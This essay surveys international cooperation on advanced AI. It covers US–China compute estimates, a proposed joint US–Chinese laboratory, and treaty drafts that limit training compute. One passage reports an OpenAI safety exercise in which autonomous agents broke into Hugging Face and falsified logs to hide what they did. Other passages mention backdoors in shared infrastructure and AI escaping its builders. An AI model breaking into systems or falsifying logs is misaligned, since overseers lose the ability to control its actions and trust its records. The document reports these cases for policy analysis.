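# Bilateral and multilateral cooperation on advanced AI development

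## Ways for states to cooperate on advanced AI

International cooperation on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement in which states share information about powerful AI systems, agree on rules for them or build them together. The usual argument for it is that a system built in one country can do harm in another, whose government has no authority over the builder. People who accept this argument disagree about where to begin. Some would start with the United States and China, the two leading powers in AI, and include more states later if that works. Others would start with many states, since nearly all of them will be affected by what the two leaders build.

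### How many states, and how deep

States cooperating on advanced AI have to choose both the number of parties and the depth of cooperation. The parties can be two states, a group, or every state. They can exchange information, agree on rules that each applies at home, or develop AI jointly. The dispute is often framed as bilateral (between two states) against multilateral (among three or more), which conflates the two choices. The number of parties doesn't determine the depth, since two states could share a laboratory while all the members of the United Nations did no more than exchange reports.

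*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes forms of cooperation mainly by depth. In what it calls coordination, parties state shared views or pursue common goals separately, while in collaboration they do the work together. Its example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a shared intent about how AI should develop, without any joint effort to act on it. Its example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that examine AI models.

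The table below gives one real or proposed example for each combination that has one.

| | Exchange information | Agree rules | Develop AI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two states** | US–Chinese channel for AI incidents (agreed September 2026) | US–Chinese pledge on human control of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | French–British research on training models across separate computing centres |
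| **A group of states** | Technical exchanges among national AI safety institutes | Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Proposed partnership of mid-sized economies |
| **All states** | The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a panel of experts | Proposed worldwide halt to work on the most advanced AI | None under way |

These examples differ greatly in weight. In the nuclear pledge, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans will keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi apparently went further. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on television that the two had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes,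 no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, so either side could later dispute what it covered.

The French–British case is also modest. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites joint work on federated learning by GENCI, a French public computing body, and the University of Bristol. In federated learning, each computing centre trains a shared model on its own data and passes on only its changes to the model. The work is research on a technique, far from a project to build a leading system, but it suggests that joint development does not require a single site or pooled data.

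"A group of states" can also mean very different things. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have substantial AI resources but are too small to keep up alone. Their group excludes the two leaders, the United States and China. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought that its author presents as work in progress, describes a US-led version. As Forethought summarises the idea, other countries would get real influence over a fairly small number of decisions, while the US government ran the project day to day. Both designs are multilateral and involve joint development, but a government in Paris or Seoul would have far more say in the first.

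Starting with two powers does not rule out working with many countries. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. Two months later, Xi was in Washington for talks with Trump. The think tank Brookings lists widening the US–Chinese dialogue to other countries among the questions the two governments still have to settle.

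How closely states cooperate affects what they put at risk, however many take part. Bucknall and colleagues describe several dangers in working with a rival on AI safety. The work may improve the rival's systems more than one's own, which is a problem of relative gains. It may also expose secrets, and a partner could plant a "backdoor", a hidden way in, in shared infrastructure. A short incident report can leave out how a system works, but engineers who build a system together cannot keep that from each other for long.

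Bucknall and colleagues give cost as one reason for deep cooperation. States pool money and expertise when a technology costs more than any one of them can afford, as rival powers have done for the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. This reason applies well to mid-sized economies but rather poorly to the United States and China, where developers already build leading models separately. The argument for a joint US–Chinese laboratory therefore has to rest mainly on something else, such as safety or mutual reassurance.

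### What the agreements would be about

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's output fits the examples or goals its developers have set. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today.

Training an AI model produces its *model weights*, which are numbers stored in one or more files. Anyone who copies these files has the model without repeating the training. Some developers publish their weights, and Werbach (2025) notes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that leading Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have committed to doing so. A state outside an agreement can then run a capable model that it could never have trained. An agreement limiting who may *have* a model therefore probably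 needs many more signatories than one limiting who may *train* one.

*Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. Analysts often count it in equivalents of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak number of operations per second, at 8-bit precision, by the H100's, so a chip with half the H100's peak speed counts as 0.5. The measure is convenient but a little crude, since real performance also depends on memory and on how fast chips can pass data to each other.

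Two further terms describe systems that may come later. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Authors set different thresholds for AGI, so two forecasts of it may refer to different levels of ability. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system 1,000 times smarter than humans in every field.

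Unfortunately, the second term now also has a diplomatic meaning. After the September 2026 summit, the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). When Bessent speaks of rules for SI, he means military AI in general, including existing systems.

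### Why the United States and China

The case for treating the United States and China as the natural pair for cooperation rests largely on compute. Abecassis and colleagues report that the United States had about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, almost five times China's 231,000. China had about three times as many as the other six members of the G7 combined, which had 79,000.

The totals are much too low, though. They come from a list of known computing clusters compiled by Epoch AI, a research institute, which estimated in March 2025 that the list covered only 10–20% of the world's AI compute. The list included less than 4% of Google's own chips, almost none of the chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia made for sale in China. Epoch AI warns that any country's share could easily be wrong by five percentage points or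 more. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese data as a lower bound. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI (2026), estimates world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, about twelve times the October 2025 figures for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 combined.

In October 2026, Epoch AI used a different method, based on customs records, and estimated that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists both this result and a separate estimate of smuggling, which allows a rough check. The median smuggling estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, or about a third of all Chinese compute. That implies a Chinese total of about two million, which is about 12% of Stanford's world figure and close to the customs-based share. It also implies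 that the October 2025 count included only about a ninth of China's compute. The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the second digit of any of these figures is unreliable.

Despite the uncertainty, the United States is far ahead, China is a distant second, and every other country is well behind. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from methods that count different chips, so comparing them doesn't show that China has fallen back. The absolute numbers also go out of date quickly, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

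A cluster's location is also an imperfect guide to who uses it, because developers rent computing power across borders through cloud services. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) stresses this limitation of the cluster list. The US Commerce Department evidently recognises the problem, since in November 2026 it tightened access to advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent capacity. Another measure is the compute used to train models. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which draws on Epoch AI's database of notable models and runs to August 2026, attributes nearly all estimated training compute for frontier models to the United States and China.

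An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the capacity to train frontier models, and one that included neither would cover little of it. That is a strong reason to include both, but it doesn't show that they could manage without other states. According to Stanford HAI, a single company in Taiwan, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, so both powers depend on a supplier based in the territory that is their most dangerous point of dispute.

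### One model, civilian and military

The two states that matter most for compute are also military rivals, and they cannot cleanly separate cooperation on AI from military competition because frontier models are general-purpose. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software so that the bank can repair it can also find the flaw for an intruder, and a model that summarises documents for a law firm can summarise intercepted messages. Developers can forbid military use in a licence, as Meta did for most such uses of its Llama models, but a licence is a legal promise and does not change what the model can do.

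In 2026, a safety exercise by OpenAI resulted in the kind of intrusion expected from a hostile cyber unit. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, thinks the main obstacle to US–Chinese agreement on AI safety is that both governments want abilities they also have reason to fear: AI that discovers unknown software flaws, persuades people to become spies or sabotages other AI systems. He thinks neither is likely to give these abilities up, and a ban on "dangerous" AI would cut into capabilities that each military wants to keep. Some agreements may still be possible, because neither side gains from a system that escapes its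 own builders, and Werbach regards that as shared ground.

Taiwan, a self-ruled democracy that Beijing claims as its own, is the main territorial dispute in the rivalry. At the Beijing summit of May 2026, Xi warned that mishandling the issue could lead to conflict between China and the United States, the Georgian outlet Commersant reported. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, describes Taiwan as a critical partner and a key point in the First Island Chain, the line of islands off the East Asian coast, and urges Trump not to bargain over arms sales to it. Fast AI-assisted decisions would matter most in a crisis there. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide and act faster than their opponents. He worries that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

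Both states also have nuclear weapons, which is why the 2024 pledge dealt with those first. They also conduct cyber operations against each other in peacetime, without a declaration of war to mark the start. Bessent has called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but Beijing presumably sees that lead as the threat.

### Companies build the leading models

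Governments would sign these agreements, but private firms build nearly all the systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Private firms also own most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Public machines are much smaller. Germany's Jupiter, one of Europe's main public supercomputers, has 24,000 AI chips, while plans for Colossus 2, a private site in Tennessee, called for 550,000.

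Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so a government that wants to know who is training what may have to ask a developer, a cloud company and the data center's operator.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even to exchange information, the Chinese and US governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Only then could they decide which incidents to share with each other. Rules on AI training would require similar domestic powers. China already requires licensing assessments for chatbots, while the Trump administration is sceptical of broad regulation.

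Joint development would require the most from companies. Abecassis and colleagues observe that frontier developers protect their methods mainly as trade secrets and file few patents that others could read. A state can contribute money, electricity and buildings to a shared project on its own authority, but it would have to buy the knowledge of how to train a frontier model, compel companies to disclose it, or hire away the people who have it.

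## The case for a joint US–Chinese laboratory

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed a shared laboratory in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), published in Lawfare, an American website on law and national security. They base their argument on mutual reassurance rather than cost. In their view, each country would be safer if it could be sure that the other had no better AI than its own, and a shared laboratory could give both that assurance.

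### From the race to the laboratory

The argument starts from the danger of a race. If advanced AI would give its first owner a military advantage that no rival could overcome, the country in second place can either attack while it still has a chance or wait and live at the winner's mercy. Scholars call a war fought for this reason *preventive*. If Goldstein and Salib are right, a race is dangerous even for the side that is winning.

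One remedy would be for both sides to agree not to build the technology. Goldstein and Salib think this works much better for missiles than for AI. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing and hospitals, but one that gives up frontier models also gives up the medicines, research and wealth they might produce. Goldstein and Salib therefore call AI disarmament a "nonstarter". That conclusion seems too quick, because their argument counts against giving up advanced AI for good but much less against a temporary limit on new models that leaves existing ones in use.

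A country that gives its rival a copy of an AI model still has the model, whereas it would lose a missile by giving it away. The leader could therefore easily remove its rival's disadvantage by sending over each new model, and if both sides always had the same model, neither could win the race.

Neither side has much reason to believe the other's promise to share its models. A government could keep its best model secret and hand over an inferior one, and the recipient would struggle to tell. Goldstein and Salib call this the credibility problem. They propose that both countries get their models from a single laboratory, which would have to be the best in the world. Neither government would then have to trust the other's claims about what it is sharing, provided that no better model exists elsewhere.

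### Whether the trailing power would attack

States have fought preventive wars before, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that they would fight one over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail, since it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a national AI programme. Bombing data centres would mean striking a nuclear-armed state over work that looks harmless.

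Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government might take that risk again if it could see that its rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, since so many advanced chips come from there. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, also analyses variables that affect this danger.

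Analysts also disagree about how bad second place would be. Some fear that AI could find an enemy's missile submarines or make missile defence reliable, which would leave the enemy's nuclear weapons useless. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. If he is right, the loser of the race would still have its nuclear deterrent and much less reason to attack.

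Preventive war therefore seems to be a real risk, but only if the trailing government believes that AI will be decisive, sees that its rival is close, and expects an attack to work. It might not believe all of this until late in the race, when there would be little time left to set up a joint laboratory.

### How the laboratory would work

Goldstein and Salib propose merging two of the most successful American and Chinese developers, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, which would become "OpenSeek". The laboratory would offer the highest pay and the most computing power to recruit the best researchers from both countries. Both governments would direct their AI investments to it. In an earlier essay, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Goldstein and Salib suggest one American and one Chinese chief executive. The two governments would have equal control and take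 equal shares of the profits through taxes.

The laboratory would train one base model, the general model produced by the main round of training. It would then make a version for each country by *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training that adjusts how a model behaves. Each version would suit its country's political context and values.

Finally, the two countries would divide their *inference compute*, the processing power used to run models, roughly equally. Even the best model is of little use to a country without chips to run it. A country with 10,000 times less compute than its rival could run only about one ten-thousandth as many copies. If those copies do the work of engineers or intelligence analysts, having more of them gives a country more power.

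Researchers may be the easiest part of a joint laboratory to combine. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. American firms have also set up joint ventures in China to reach its customers and hire its engineers. A joint venture would be much harder to run if both countries' armed forces wanted its main product.

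The need for government money is less clear. Goldstein and Salib suggest that frontier AI may eventually cost more than private investors can pay. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for a leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2028, though they warn that the figures are unreliable. They also cite an expectation that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. If these figures are right, private firms could pay for leading clusters for some years. The laboratory would need governments mainly for permission to share chips, models and staff with a military rival.

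### Dividing the compute

In the October 2025 figures, the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents and China had 231,000, for a total of 1,310,000. Under an equal split, each would have 655,000. The United States would give up about 424,000, or 39% of its stock, and China's stock would nearly triple.

This calculation divides the whole counted stock, whereas Goldstein and Salib would divide only the compute that runs models. The distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, since many chips can both train and run models.

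The October 2025 count also missed most of the world's chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of about 20 million worldwide. Customs records suggest that the United States has 72% of the world total, which would be about 14.4 million. The table compares the two splits.

| H100-equivalents | October 2025 count | Rough estimate of full stocks |
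|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 | 14.4 million |
| China | 231,000 | 2.8 million |
| Equal share | 655,000 | 8.6 million |
| US transfer | 424,000 | 5.8 million |
| Transfer as share of US stock | 39% | 40% |

The percentages are close because they depend only on the ratio between the two stocks. If the United States has *U* and China has *C*, the United States gives up a fraction ½(1 − *C*/*U*) of its stock. Undercounting both countries by the same factor leaves this fraction unchanged. The number of chips is much less certain, and differs between the two estimates by a factor of almost 14. ChinaTalk's estimate includes about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese users rent abroad, so the second column may count some chips twice.

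The larger transfer, an equal split of national stocks, would require the United States to hand over 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. Even if all three gave up everything they used, the transfer would also have to include chips that serve ordinary cloud customers.

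The choice of unit would also be open to dispute. Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which ChinaTalk counts as about 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 does fewer calculations per second. But the H20 has a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk says it is arguably better than the H100 at running models, which is the use Goldstein and Salib care about. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's estimated stock would rise to about 4.1 million and the American transfer would fall by more than 600,000.

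A single transfer would also go out of date quickly, so the two governments would have to divide new chips as well as old ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled in 2025, from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Abecassis and colleagues put China's expected spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at nearly $100 billion, about a third of the American figure. Dividing the two countries' spending for that year equally would move about $100 billion from the American side to the Chinese side.

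The governments would then have to decide where to keep the chips. Washington could switch off China's share in a crisis if it stayed in American data centres, but could not get the chips back if they moved to China.

### Why the leader would agree

Goldstein and Salib illustrate the leader's incentives with a ten-mile footrace in which the winner receives $50 million and the loser is killed. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at mile zero, should probably run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

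Suppose two countries are racing to develop advanced AI, losing is nine times as bad as winning is good, and cancelling the race leaves both sides where they are. Racing is then worth the risk only for a country with more than a 90% chance of winning, so two evenly matched countries should both prefer to stop.

Goldstein and Salib also consider a race with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the last because better AI speeds up further progress. They argue that evenly matched rivals still gain little by racing, since each can match the other's investment. But they accept that the side already winning should invest more.

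Goldstein and Salib's case for cooperation is strongest when the two countries are equals, but the United States has several times as much compute as China. They also wrote in March 2025 that the best publicly known Chinese model was a generation behind the best American one. Under an equal split of compute, the leader gives up the most when the gap is widest. A clear leader's main remaining reason to agree is fear of a preventive attack, so a US president who doubts that China would attack has little reason to give up two-fifths of the country's compute.

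American policy has been far from this proposal. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle for AI Model Supremacy* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the stated aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Even supporters of talks tend to want much less than a shared laboratory. A July 2026 Brookings article advised excluding export controls and access to American models from negotiations, but a joint laboratory would require agreement on both.

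Some people also see an American lead as good for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay on AI has reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, argues that the leading country can use part of its lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China will not attack first and that the American government will care enough about safety to slow down. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* is more pessimistic about both powers, arguing that states will race even when catastrophe is likely because they regard certain defeat as worse. This leaves room for Goldstein and Salib's laboratory, which is meant to offer an alternative to defeat, but both governments would have to find that alternative believable.

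The leading country could instead keep its advantage and try to reassure its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another state's existence. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how a model should behave. The United States would give up far less by doing this than by sharing its compute. But *Demonstrating Restraint* acknowledges that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour, and Beijing would still have to believe that the United States had no other model that lacked the rule.

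China's interest in the bargain is also uncertain. It would gain a great deal of compute, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is currently racing to superintelligence. They see the idea of a race as largely American and worry that talk of one could push China into joining. If they are right, the United States might avoid a race by not starting one, and a joint laboratory would be a costly way to prevent it.

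### Whether secret projects would remain attractive

Goldstein and Salib expect each government to worry that the other is racing in secret. They reply that the most powerful systems need large, conspicuous industrial sites. They also think the two sides need to be open only about their best models, so inspectors could pay less attention to ordinary laboratories. Their precedent is New START, a US–Russian nuclear treaty with inspection rules, though they acknowledge that its inspections have broken down.

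Large sites can be hard to hide. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. National totals are much harder to establish. The top of ChinaTalk's range for Chinese compute is more than two and a half times the bottom, mainly because outsiders know little about smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Washington would need a better estimate than this to be confident that no rival project existed, and inspectors might be able to produce one.

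Sharing also makes cheating easier in one respect. Both governments would have the base model, so a secret project could start from the best model in the world and try to improve it a little, which would probably take much less compute than training a new model from scratch. The equal split would also give each country a large stock of chips at home for running models, and it could use some of them for the extra training. Goldstein and Salib's point about conspicuous sites therefore applies best to a project that has to start from scratch.

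Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. A project's size would then be a poor guide to whether it matters.

A small secret lead might not be worth much, though. Both sides would start from the same model, and spies could steal the improvements, which is one reason some analysts expect any AI advantage to be short-lived. If AI can speed up its own development, however, a lead of a few weeks might grow into a decisive one, and the temptation to cheat would be strong. Otherwise, cheating would gain little, but the original race would also be less dangerous and the laboratory less necessary.

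### Whether shared weights could be guarded

The laboratory is meant to give both governments its models, so it needs to protect the weights only from third parties. Both states would hold copies, each with its own data centres and contractors to secure and spies to guard against, and one successful theft from either would expose the weights. Abecassis and colleagues note that the most advanced closed models have reportedly already passed national security risk thresholds that call for strong protection of their weights. DeepSeek would presumably have to stop publishing its weights.

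A common base model would also give each side detailed knowledge of the other's AI. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier models with carefully designed inputs. If both armed forces used versions of one model, each could search its own copy for weaknesses and try them on the other's. Fine-tuning might remove some of these weaknesses, but neither side could be sure which. Both militaries would therefore have a reason to build their own models, which the laboratory is supposed to make unnecessary.

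### Whether one laboratory would be safer

Goldstein and Salib also argue that a joint laboratory would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Racing countries have a reason to spend less on safety, because caution could make them lose their lead. Rendall and colleagues also see a race as dangerous because it leaves less time for safety research, takes money and people away from it, and encourages secrecy.

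But the laboratory would reassure people only while it stayed ahead of every other developer. Goldstein and Salib do not propose shutting down its competitors, so it would be under pressure from private firms, other countries and possible secret projects. They also count the free exchange of ideas between American and Chinese researchers as a benefit because it speeds up progress, though faster progress leaves less time to make each new model safe.

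The two governments could remove this pressure by making the laboratory a true monopoly. Rendall and colleagues compare such proposals with early plans to put atomic energy under international control, and they expect some of the same obstacles. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in the United States. A shared monopoly would concentrate power too, and each country might face a similar risk. If both countries relied on a single base model, a hidden fault in it could also affect them both.

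Much would depend on who could stop a training run. If either chief executive could, the laboratory might be cautious but slow, and could fall behind. If both had to agree to stop, one country could keep a dangerous run going. Goldstein and Salib propose equal control without settling this, and they say that many details remain to be worked out.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares private, national and international projects on seven desirable properties and favours a partnership led by the United States with its allies. Such a partnership would avoid sharing models with a military rival, but it would exclude China, which would still have the reasons for fear that Goldstein and Salib began with.

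Countries may be able to get some of the safety benefit without a joint laboratory. Rendall and colleagues think collaborative safety research could succeed even if larger plans fail, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that governments work together on verification technology, since every country would benefit from its wide adoption and the expertise is spread across several countries. These proposals would not prevent a race, but they don't require a country to hand over its best model.

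### What private owners would be owed

The proposal requires two companies to merge, and their owners would want to be paid. Goldstein and Salib explain how the two governments would divide the tax revenue but not what shareholders would receive. The American government could offer to buy the American company or try to force a sale. If it took private property for public use, the Constitution would require it to pay just compensation. That amount would be hard to determine because the value of a leading AI developer depends heavily on future profits, which nobody can estimate well.

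Buying the laboratories would not secure the chips, because large cloud companies own most of them. An equal split would take a large part of those companies' chips. Public machines are probably less of an alternative than they once were. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that industry's share of the computing power in its dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The cloud companies would expect payment for their hardware and for the loss of customers they could no longer serve.

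Companies outside the merger would pose a different problem. Epoch AI estimates that the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's superintelligence laboratory own roughly a third of the world's compute, although they use much of it for other purposes. Either might build a better model than OpenSeek. The American government would then have to bring that company into the project, restrict it, or outspend it. Bringing it in or restricting it would create further claims for compensation.

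China could offer owners something in return, such as access to its market, which has persuaded American firms to accept Chinese partners before. But owners who believe their company is close to building the most valuable technology in history may not sell half of the company for that.

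## The case for a US–Chinese agreement on limits that other states join

Under an agreement on limits, the United States and China would keep their own developers and agree only on what nobody may build, then bring in other states. They would not have to divide their chips or merge two of their best companies, as a shared laboratory would require. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argued that an "AI deal" with China could define Donald Trump's legacy, and two groups have since worked out in detail what a deal might contain. Both proposals would leave existing models in use, which would limit the loss of benefits that leads Goldstein and Salib to reject AI disarmament.

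### What the MIRI draft would prohibit

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a halt that could last decades, until researchers know how to make such systems safe, and they think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify it.

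Supporters of such an agreement would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| What a developer wants to do | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Train a model with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Train a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Prior approval and monitoring |
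| Train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Train an existing model further, with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only at a declared, monitored site |

The limits on chips help enforce the limits on training. Few individuals own 16 H100s, because they cost about $500,000 in 2025. At peak speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A developer who wanted to break the ban in secret would have to wait a very long time or link many small clusters, which the draft also forbids.

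The upper limit of 10²⁴ operations is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using all of these models. The limit is low to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms. On past trends, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the limit after one year.

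The draft therefore also restricts research. Governments would prohibit work that makes general-purpose models more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the prohibited work, which would make them easier to track. These research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the draft to extend to other countries, because a government can more easily accept rules on where large computers are located than on what its scientists may study.

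Industry would object too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, estimates that the largest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. Under the draft, the companies could use those clusters to run existing models but not to train better ones.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was ready for such an agreement in 2025, so they propose adopting it in stages. States would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as political support grew. They would have 120 days after the full agreement took effect to move all larger clusters to declared sites. Arms control has often developed gradually, and stages would let governments act before they accept the case for a halt. But Scher and colleagues warn that delay spreads chips more widely and makes them harder to find, so a slow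 start could undermine the later stages.

The draft is less definite about how the halt would end. Its suggested conditions include a record, over several years, of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on the risks and the most promising remedies, to help the two countries agree on conditions for resuming development. The survey could help the two governments agree, but it would be a weak basis for telling other countries when they may resume, because it would leave out their experts.

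### Why only two governments could amend it

Any state could join the MIRI agreement, but at first only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council that governs it. The Council would set policy, approve the budget and appoint the head of a technical body, which would run inspections and propose changes to the limits. The Council could act only if both members agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

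Scher and colleagues keep the Council small because they want the rules to change quickly. They describe their thresholds as guesses, which one discovery could make obsolete. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. If something similar happened during a halt, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, the Council would have to approve the change, and two governments can do so faster than dozens.

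The two governments could still disagree. If one vetoed a change, the old limit would stay in place while better algorithms let developers build more capable systems within it. The veto therefore favours whichever government wants looser rules, unless the research ban stops algorithms from improving. Each new Council member would add another veto, which is a reason to keep the Council small but doesn't show that these two governments would use their power well.

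The draft lets the Council expand, and Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their interests. They leave the choice of members to negotiation. The Council could also invite other states to its debates and show them sensitive information without giving them a vote. The more powerful states would probably want a vote, and each additional vote would make the rules slower to change.

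### The bargain in Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released its own proposal, *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario subtitled "Plan A". The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the summary in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), they agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

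Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, the US and Chinese governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would continue to train and sell models there. The governments would set a ceiling on what the models can do and raise it in both countries at the same time.

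Plan A allows much more development than the MIRI draft. The AI Futures Project also considered a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S. According to the blogger hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the group expects such a pause to collapse within years or decades, and fears that someone might build superintelligence in secret before then. Plan A instead pauses development when AI reaches expert level and puts AI systems to work on alignment during the pause.

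Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explained the other main terms in a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Developers would publish how they train their models, and other companies and countries would be able to catch up. The two powers would also make it possible to destroy any computing capacity built after the deal, so that a renewed race would not start with far more compute than before. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where each could destroy the other's machines with less risk of starting a war. Mongolia and Canada would presumably want a say in a US–Chinese agreement that put potential targets on their territory.

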